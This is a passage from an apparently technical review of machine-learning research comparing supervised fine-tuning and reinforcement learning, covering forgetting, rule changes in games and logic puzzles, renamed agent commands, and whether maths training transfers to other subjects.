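Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint to report for each method by its average score on the test conditions, excluding the old-rule test. A developer choosing a checkpoint would not have those results, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic for every method. The evidence comes from two tasks and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers ask for tests on more models and on longer interactive tasks.

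### Penalties for moving away from the base model

If the base model can follow new rules and fine-tuning destroys the ability, it might help to limit how far the model moves. Lin and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the SFT loss L. In one version, the total is

L + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages large changes to the weights. In the other version, the penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the base model.

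The weight penalty gave the better results on Sokoban, but they were uneven. With the penalty at its strongest setting, Llama solved between 0.48 and 0.67 of the puzzles with new names, up from 0, but its score with the usual commands was 0.77, compared with 0.93 at the weakest setting. At the weakest setting, Qwen scored 0.99 with the usual commands and 0.67 with numbers, but only 0.17 with letters and 0.12 with mixed symbols. Its old-rule score dropped to 0.01, so the penalty had stopped Qwen from following the old rule without making it reliable under the new one.

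The penalties helped little on cards. Llama's best results with face cards worth 5 and 7 were 0.18 and 0.25, and these came with a much lower score under the training rule. Qwen hardly improved. A strong KL penalty reduced Llama's score under the training rule from 0.71 to 0.10.

One reason for the KL penalty's weakness may be that it compares the two models only on the training examples. All of those state the old rule, so the penalty does not directly protect the base model's response to a new one. (For Qwen on Sokoban, the published results at the two lower KL settings are identical to Llama's, probably because of a copying mistake, and are best ignored.)

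### Knights who lie

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar failure in logic puzzles before the dispute over SFT and RL began. The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Then Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann must be a knave and Ben a knight.

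The researchers used small changes like this to measure memorisation. Let Acc be the fraction of puzzles that a model solves, and CR the fraction of those that it still solves after a change. The memorisation score is

Acc × (1 − CR)

If a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and then fails 360 of those 900 after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A high score means the model often solves a puzzle but can't solve a closely related one.

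Ordinary mistakes can also raise the score. A model that solved each puzzle with probability 0.7 would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 even if it had memorised nothing, assuming its errors were independent. So it is important to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones. Xie and colleagues did this and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of islanders. On training puzzles with eight islanders, the memorisation score was about 50%. Changing the logic of a puzzle hurt performance more than most changes to its language, such as giving the islanders unusual names or using another pair of words for the two roles.

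Swapping the roles, so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth, was the exception. Accuracy was close to 0, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associated knights with honesty and disregarded the new definition. Scoring the answers by the usual definitions, as Lin and colleagues did in their games, would help test this.

The association is also common in ordinary text, so pretraining may contribute to the failure as much as fine-tuning does. This makes the swap a harder test than the renamed Sokoban commands, because an asterisk has no usual direction for the model to unlearn. Lin and colleagues did not try a comparable Sokoban prompt, in which "up" would mean down.

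The models learned to reason despite memorising. Training on puzzles with one number of islanders generally improved performance with other numbers, even when the examples contained only answers. After training on 10,000 answer-only examples with eight islanders, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Yet models trained in this way failed almost completely when the definitions were swapped.

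A few months later, a different group used the memorisation score to compare RL with SFT. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the SFT model on correct answers sampled from the original model. SFT raised the memorisation score quickly and improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. RL improved accuracy much more, with little or no rise in memorisation. But the SFT examples were the shortest correct answers, while the RL model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers tested changed and reordered statements but not swapped roles.

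Newer versions of the puzzle routinely vary the terms. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version from the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym, with heroes and villains in some examples and knights and knaves in others. This should make a model less dependent on particular words, but it doesn't teach the model that a knight may lie.

### Renamed commands outside Sokoban

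Agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, for example to search a shop's website or query a database. Developers often fine-tune them on records of a stronger model doing the same tasks, and those records usually contain one fixed set of commands. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded the commands in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. Agent-FLAN, a model with ALFWorld in its training data, completed 67.2% of tasks with the original commands and between 1.5% and 52.2% with each of five rewordings. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had no such fine-tuning, completed 22.4% with the original commands and at least 17.9% with each rewording.

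Fu and colleagues then trained a model on many invented environments, with examples in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. The model's success rate was 44.8% with the original commands and at least as high after every rewording. It succeeded less often than Agent-FLAN on the original task, but its success rate was far more stable when the commands were reworded. Because the training combined varied environments with corrected mistakes, the rewording test does not show how much each contributed.

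In a broader test, reported in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed commands in 16 environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols, but kept each command's description. On a shopping task, the score of the middle-sized model in the fine-tuned AgentLM family fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. In one example, another fine-tuned agent kept trying to "click" after the prompt had replaced that command with "press", even though the environment listed the valid commands.

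The damage was often smaller. Google's Gemma3-12B scored 38.7 on simulated science tasks before fine-tuning and 84.7 after. With renamed commands, the fine-tuned model scored 57.1 and 50.6, well below 84.7 but still above its original score. Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its large gain on the shopping task. Fine-tuning had taught these models something useful about the tasks, but it had also made them more likely to use the old names.

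Gu and colleagues measured the preference for old names directly by offering each command under both its old and its new name. For each task, they counted the uses of each name, added 1 to both counts, and divided the old-name count by the new-name count. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks, so a score of 1 means no overall preference. In ALFWorld, the same AgentLM model scored 15.5, compared with 1.23 for an untuned Qwen3-14B. But on the shopping task it scored 1.00, even though renaming had almost eliminated its success there. A model's choice between two available names evidently does not always predict how well it will do when the old name is gone.

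The preference also changed during training. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data, its score on database tasks with the original commands rose early on, while its score with renamed commands fell. Later, the renamed score recovered and the gap narrowed, though the recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. A developer who watched only the original score could easily have stopped training when the model depended most on the old names.

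## Following the card game through training

Chu and colleagues compared SFT and RL from one starting checkpoint per task. Jin and colleagues repeated the card experiment with the same Llama model and with Qwen2.5-7B, but tested many checkpoints during training. Accuracy under the new rule rose briefly during SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. RL later recovered part of the lost accuracy. Several research groups have tried to explain why SFT has this effect, and their explanations only partly agree.

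### An early peak

Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's at 120 of 800. The loss under the training rule continued to fall after that, on held-out hands as well as training hands. This is not overfitting in the usual sense, and a developer who watched only the held-out loss would have had no reason to stop. (Maths training can follow the opposite course, with an early fall and a later recovery.)

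Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, 80% of attempts had an illegal format and the model solved no hands. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost disappeared and the model solved 12.4% of hands. The score reached 17.5% at checkpoint 140.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The test had 234 hands, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points near the peak. From checkpoint 60 to 150 the scores averaged 15.6% and varied between 13.2% and 17.5% with no clear trend, so the peak looks more like a plateau. The later fall is far too large to be noise, as another SFT run on the card game shows.

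| SFT checkpoint | Solved under training rule | Solved under new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 400 | 37.6% | 11.5% |
| 800 | 64.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

Stopping training early, at checkpoint 100, would have preserved most of the model's ability under the new rule but left it able to solve only a quarter of the hands under the old one.

Between checkpoints 50 and 140, the loss on the new-rule answers rose even though accuracy improved. Jin and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into two steps. They think the model was getting worse at giving the face cards their new values but better at finding a formula once it had the right values. For illustration, if the model used the new values in 60% of hands and solved 20% of those, its accuracy would be 12%. With shares of 50% and 35%, accuracy would rise to 17.5%, and with 7% and 70%, it would fall to about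 5%.

The error counts give this explanation little support. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, only 3–8% of attempts contained an invalid number, while 83–92% ended without a solution. If using a king as 10 counted as an invalid number, the model was mostly using the new values and failing at the arithmetic. The counts stop at checkpoint 150, before the main decline. Scoring later answers by the old rule, as Lin and colleagues did, would show how much of that decline came from the model returning to the old values.

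### What RL restored

Jin and colleagues next started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. With PPO, RL improved Llama's score under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not exceed the best score from early SFT. They also ran Qwen with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of hands solved for some of the results.

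| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

Of the 16 starting checkpoints, RL raised the new-rule score for the eight between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it for the other eight. Most of the individual differences are within sampling error, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance.

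The best score after RL was 19.7%, the same as the best score in the SFT run, which supports the claim that RL did not pass the peak. But that claim leaves out RL's advantage under the training rule, where the RL model solved 48% of hands and the SFT model with the same score solved only 20%. A developer who cared about both rules would choose the RL model.

Jin and colleagues think RL has a limited window because PPO needs a balance of successes and failures. They estimate that RL is useful when the success rate under the training rule is roughly 40–80%. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 40%, 0.16 at 80% and only 0.05 at 95%. They also found that the advantages in the PPO updates centred near 0 and were fairly evenly spread inside the window, but tended to bunch together outside it.

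Qwen's results do not fit this explanation well. Between checkpoints 1,200 and 1,600 its success rate was 61–68%, well within the proposed range, yet RL lowered its new-rule score every time. Its success rate was 32.1% at both checkpoint 300 and checkpoint 500, but RL lowered the new-rule score when it started from checkpoint 300 and raised it when it started from checkpoint 500. RL may need a mixture of successes and failures to learn the training task. But training never rewards the model for using the new card values, so having that mixture does not guarantee a better score under the new rule.

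Other studies suggest that the window depends on the model and the task. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the SFT data, and training collapsed in the 1-pass and 16-pass runs. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), too much SFT ruined later RL for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model but not for a larger DeepSeek model. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that a checkpoint could be too early for RL, but a model that fitted its SFT data very closely was still a good starting point.

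Jin and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the card game by training Qwen models on general reasoning examples and then using RL on maths. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after RL. The base model had the highest average, so there was no early rise like the one in the card game. This makes it more likely that the card-game rise came from learning an unfamiliar format and some arithmetic. After RL, the model beat its starting score on two of the six benchmarks.

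### What changed in the weights

Jin and colleagues also tried to identify which changes in the weights mattered. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as

W = UΣVᵀ

The singular vectors are the columns of V, which are directions in the input, and the columns of U, which are the corresponding directions in the output. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, are how much the matrix stretches each input direction when mapping it to its output direction.

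For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) has the same singular values, so it stretches by the same amounts, but it sends the results in different directions, turning (1, 0) into (0, 3).

Suppose the first of these is a model's matrix early in training, and the late matrix has rows (0, 0.9) and (3.1, 0), so its singular values are 3.1 and 0.9. If we put back the early values but keep the late vectors, the matrix still sends (1, 0) to (0, 3). If we put back the early vectors but keep the late values, the rows become (3.1, 0) and (0, 0.9), which is almost the early matrix.

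The researchers did this swap with the models' attention and MLP matrices, which hold most of their weights, replacing parts of the final SFT model with parts from the checkpoint at the peak. Restoring the singular values had almost no effect under either rule, but restoring the singular vectors had large effects. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered performance under the new rule, while restoring them in the first 30 layers badly damaged performance under the training rule. Qwen's new-rule score changed much less. After RL, restoring the earlier vectors generally lowered Llama's scores under both rules.

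This shows where the weights changed, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The singular values had barely changed, by 0.005 or less in the matrices the researchers plotted, so restoring them had almost no effect, and restoring all the vectors nearly restored the whole earlier matrix. We would expect the same result after almost any small update, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, and nearly all the ways to change it involve its vectors. The partial swaps are more informative because they suggest that particular layers matter for the new rule in Llama.

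Jin and colleagues also tried an intervention during training. If U and V now contain only the strongest directions, and G is the ordinary SFT gradient, they replaced G with

(I − UUᵀ) G (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each update that involves those directions. At checkpoint 800, the protected model solved 11.5% of hands under the new rule, compared with 6.0% after ordinary SFT. At checkpoint 1,200 the scores were 7.7% and 4.7%. Accuracy under the training rule was similar. Protection gave the higher new-rule score at 9 of the 12 checkpoints, but the protected model still lost half of its early score. The experiment would say more about these directions if it included a comparison that protected the same number of randomly chosen ones.

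### One correct formula among several

Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because a hand can have more than one solution. With cards worth 1, 3, 10 and 6, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (3 × 10 − 6) × 1 equal 24. SFT raises the probability of the reference formula, which lowers the probability of the others, including correct ones, because probabilities must add up to 1. RL with a checker can reward any correct formula.

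We can compare the two methods with a model that chooses among three complete answers. A softmax turns each answer's score into a probability π. An SFT step changes the reference answer's score in proportion to 1 − π and each other answer's score in proportion to −π. If each answer earns a reward R of 1 or 0, the average RL step changes its score in proportion to π(R − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward.

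| Answer | Probability | SFT step | RL step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference formula | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.10 |
| Another correct formula | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Wrong formula | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

SFT lowers the probability of the second correct formula, while RL raises it more than it raises the probability of the reference formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, RL strengthens every strategy that works, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. However, in the same paper's experiments, one SFT model outperformed the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions outside that model's training data.

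The constant rule in the training prompts better explains why the model would stop reading the value of a king and why its performance collapses in text navigation. Losing alternative formulas might make a model less flexible at arithmetic, but it does not explain either failure. Text navigation normally has one correct action at each step, so there are few alternatives to lose.

### SFT as a strange kind of RL

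Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare the two methods by rewriting the SFT gradient in the form that RL uses. Let y* be the reference answer and π(y | x) the model's probability of answer y to input x. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity changes fastest as the weights change. For one example, the gradient of the SFT loss L is

∇L = −∇ log π(y* | x)

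The same quantity can be written as a sum over all possible answers if every term except the reference is 0. Let 1[y = y*] be 1 for the reference answer and 0 for any other. Multiplying and dividing by π(y | x) gives

∇L = −Σ π(y | x) · (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

A sum weighted by π is an average over answers that the model samples, so

∇L = −E[ (1/π(y | x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

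The basic RL update, called a policy gradient, is E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]. SFT therefore resembles RL with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the reference answer, multiplied by a weight of 1/π. A reference answer with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

Wu and colleagues argue that these large weights make training unstable and harm generalisation. But the weight of 100 applies to an answer that the model would sample only once in 100 attempts, so the two factors cancel. As the softmax example shows, an SFT step never moves the reference score by more than 1 unit before multiplying by the learning rate. The important difference is that SFT still pulls strongly towards an answer to which the model gives a very low probability, whereas RL's pull weakens as that probability falls.

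Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the model's own probability to cancel the extra weight. In practice it does this separately for each token of the reference answer:

L = −Σ sg(πₜ) · log πₜ

Here πₜ is the probability of token t, and "sg" means training treats the factor as a constant. A token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its usual influence, while one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%.

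The researchers trained five models on 100,000 maths problems. The scores below are average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

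DFT can be a poor choice when a model needs to learn outputs to which it assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT reduced it to 30.14%.

The derivation explains these gains less well than it seems to. It concerns the probability of the complete answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by that probability, the smallest Qwen model scored 15.75%, slightly below its starting point. That probability is usually tiny. For example, 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. The token-level version works much better, perhaps simply because it gives less weight to unusual wording.

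None of these tests changed a stated rule. If every training example counts a king as 10, the model soon gives the token "10" a high probability, and DFT then trains on it with almost full weight. So DFT offers no obvious protection against the failure in the card game.

### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how much a model's performance on unrelated tasks drops when it learns a new one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried many training settings for both SFT and RL, then compared models with similar performance on the new task. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT substantially weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. The RL reward did not explicitly penalise moving away from the base model.

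The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on inputs from the new task:

E[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ] = E[ Σ π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x)/π(y | x)) ]

To test this over hundreds of training runs, the researchers used a small network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. They fine-tuned it to indicate whether a digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind, so "0", "4" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothes. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of the change in the weights explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

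RL tends to reach a nearby solution because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose the base model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.4. If we sample answers and keep only the correct ones, 2/3 of them will be "4" and 1/3 will be "8". This distribution is at a distance of 0.51 from the base model, measured as KL(π ‖ π₀), and no other fully correct distribution is closer. SFT on a dataset that always uses "8" would lead to a distance of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a 0/1 reward reaches the closest correct solution under certain conditions, though they note that neural networks do not generally meet them.

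Their best evidence comes from changing the SFT data. When they chose labels that kept the base model's proportions among correct digits, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL. This suggests the distribution of the answers matters more than the loss function. In a separate comparison on science questions, on-policy methods, which train on the model's own current answers, caused less forgetting whether or not they also used wrong answers.

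However, KL on the new task cannot fully explain failures after a rule change. It compares the models only on prompts that state the old rule, as does the KL penalty that Lin and colleagues tried, so it can miss a change in how the model responds to a new rule.

### Replies to *RL's Razor*

Later work has questioned both parts of the argument. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its old skill than an SFT model, even though it moved further from the base model in KL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from KL measured on inputs from the old task instead of the new one. This measure is more direct, but developers need suitable old inputs to use it. For the card game, this would mean comparing the models on prompts with changed card values.

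The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also explain much of the difference between SFT and RL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match the word probabilities of larger ones. They varied whether the small or the large model wrote the answers and kept the rest of the training the same. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2–14.0 points. The source of the answers made much less difference than the learning rate. With one of the two losses they tested, the lower rate also gave accuracy on the new task comparable to that at the higher rate.

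This is good evidence that on-policy data are not always necessary to prevent forgetting. But the small model received the large model's probabilities for every possible next word, which is much more information than ordinary SFT provides. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* (2026) points out that some earlier studies of forgetting used a fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate by new-task performance alone.

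A low learning rate does not appear to be enough to preserve new-rule performance in the card game. Jin and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for SFT, a tenth of the lower rate that Piskorz and colleagues used, and new-rule performance still declined over a long run. Piskorz and colleagues also found that on-policy data improved performance on harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the 24 puzzle, though this advantage did not reliably last after further RL.

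### Which explanations compete

Several of these explanations describe the same process at different levels. SFT pulls the model towards a particular answer even if the model gives it a low probability. This can suppress other correct answers, move the model further from its starting point and rotate its singular vectors, all at the same time. These effects are also compatible with the explanation that the prompts never vary, so the training data would not correct a model that had stopped using the rule.

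Researchers disagree mainly about what controls forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to on-policy data, while Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered much more. Both could be right about their own training methods, but they can't both have found the main cause in general. RL also doesn't always preserve old abilities. When Jin and colleagues applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B without prior SFT, its score fell from 33.9 to 15.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety benchmark.

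*RL's Razor* also has trouble explaining why RL recovers lost performance in the card game. RL starts from a late SFT checkpoint, so if it tends to stay close to its starting model, it should preserve the damage. RL also doesn't seem to return the model to its earlier state. Jin and colleagues compared the models' internal activity and found that RL moved it slightly further from that of the checkpoint where performance peaked. The recovered score may therefore come from better arithmetic or a wider choice of formulas, with little change in how often the model reads the new card values.

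## Maths training that does or does not carry over

Researchers have also compared SFT and RL by training models on maths and testing them on other subjects. These results are only indirect evidence about the card game, because the tests change the subject without changing the rules the model learned. Counting a king as 10 gives a wrong answer under the new card rule, but applying what was learned in maths doesn't necessarily give a wrong answer in chemistry. The maths studies are still useful because they vary the length of training, the examples and the strength of the starting model much more than the card experiments did.

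Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that RL on maths helped with other subjects, while SFT often made models worse outside maths. Later studies found that SFT can also carry over well, depending on how long the training lasts and where its examples come from.

### RL helped and SFT often hurt

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, on 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions with a long chain of thought, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. The RL run used the same problems. The table gives average percentage scores on three groups of four tests.

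| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT's gain on the other reasoning tests came almost entirely from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. On the remaining three, which cover science, programming and medicine, the average score was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after SFT and 46.2 after RL.

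The test most relevant to rule changes is IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions in the prompt. The base model scored 69.2, the SFT model 42.3 and the RL model 70.0. One prompt requires a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. When the SFT model wrote this email, 158 of its tokens ranked lower in the base model's predictions than in its own, compared with 14 for the RL model. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check", which are common in long maths solutions but of little use in a resignation email.

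The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate can matter more than the source of the answers. RL also had far more text to learn from. It ran for 140 steps with a batch size of 512 and 16 rollouts per question, which is about 1.1 million rollouts if the batch size counts questions. SFT made one and a half passes over its data, or about 70,000 solutions.

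Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models. Their transferability index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths)

On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, while four of the five RL models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, and all five RL models started from base models. Instruction-tuned models are better at following instructions to begin with, so they have more of that ability to lose.

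The index can also be misleading because it averages relative gains. One SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning has an index of +741.5 on other reasoning, although it got worse on two of the four tests. Nearly all of the index comes from the planning test, where the base score was so low that the relative gain was over 500%.

### A dip and a recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that some earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They trained the same base model for eight passes over 20,480 maths problems, again with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they found much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in maths, small gains in science and programming, and a fall on IFEval from 64.2% to 54.3%.

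With eight passes, the scores in other subjects fell sharply at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. The table gives averages over three training runs. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question.

| Passes over the data | GPQA-Diamond | Programming | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
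| 0.5 | 40.3% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 1 | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

The last column suggests that much of the dip came from answers running out of space. The researchers cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and with an average length of 23,300, many probably reached the limit. In one example from early in training, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation it could not solve, noted this several times and used up its tokens without answering. It had learned to write long answers but not yet to bring them to a conclusion. The model probably still had its science knowledge at the bottom of the dip.

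Piskorz and colleagues found less forgetting at a lower learning rate, but when Ren and colleagues cut the rate to a fifth, the IFEval score after one pass was 40.5% instead of 54.3%. The score may have been lower because slower training kept the model in the dip for longer.

Stopping training early seems to explain only part of the damage that Huan and colleagues reported. Their SFT run lasted about 138 steps, with 512 examples per step, and their model scored 42.3% on IFEval. Ren and colleagues' model scored about 60% after a similar number of steps with half as many examples per step.

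The recovery is also less general than it appears from these figures. Over eight passes, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. InternLM2.5-20B, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also ended with better science scores and worse IFEval scores. Longer training on maths therefore does not reliably restore the ability to follow instructions, which matters most when task rules change.

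### Repetition and overtraining

Eight passes mean more training steps as well as more repetition. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of steps and the same batch size. The model trained on repeated examples scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the one trained in a single pass scored 46.8%. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two passes over half the examples usually worked better than one pass over all of them.

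Repetition eventually did harm. With 16 passes and the usual declining learning rate, most scores held steady or improved. When the researchers doubled the rate and kept it constant, scores fell on most tests, including maths, and the answers grew longer again. This looks like ordinary overfitting, unlike the decline in the card game.

### Which examples carry over

Ren and colleagues then trained the model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. One kept only the final worked solution from each long answer, without the reasoning before it. Another, NuminaMath, had the same questions with shorter solutions written by humans, some of which skipped steps. The last came from Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the 24 puzzle, and its answers included long reasoning. The AIME column covers 30 problems from a maths competition.

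| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Maths, long reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Maths, final solutions only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's other tables give the base model 41.8% on GPQA-Diamond, so differences of two or three points mean little.)

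The most surprising result came from Countdown, an arithmetic game that contains no science. SFT on the game added about 9 points on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures from the written reasoning, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. It may also have learned to use knowledge it already had by working longer before answering.

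SFT on NuminaMath made the model worse at science, programming and following instructions, and did not improve its maths. Wu and colleagues also trained on NuminaMath when they compared SFT with DFT, so weak data may account for some of their poor SFT scores. Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to low-quality solutions, but the source of the solutions may also matter. The better ones came from a model in the same family as the base model, so their wording was probably closer to the base model's own output. *RL's Razor* would predict less forgetting for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations would require training on high-quality solutions written by people or low-quality ones written by Qwen.

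### Stronger and weaker models

Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same long solutions, and the larger models generally gained more. On GPQA-Diamond, the 14-billion-parameter model gained about 20 points and the 8-billion model about 10. The 1.7-billion model got worse, falling from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58.9% to 56.2% on a set of 500 maths problems.

Scores of 14.3% and 9.4% are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they can't reflect knowledge of science alone. After eight passes, the smallest model's GPQA answers still averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit. In one example, it found the right candidates for a number problem, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space. It had copied the wording of careful checking but could not use it to finish the problem.

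Starting ability in maths seems to matter as well as size. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was much weaker at maths before training. Countdown training raised InternLM2.5-20B's score on the 500 maths problems by less than a point, while Qwen3-14B gained nearly 14 points. General procedures are probably of little use to a model that doesn't know enough maths to apply them.

### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

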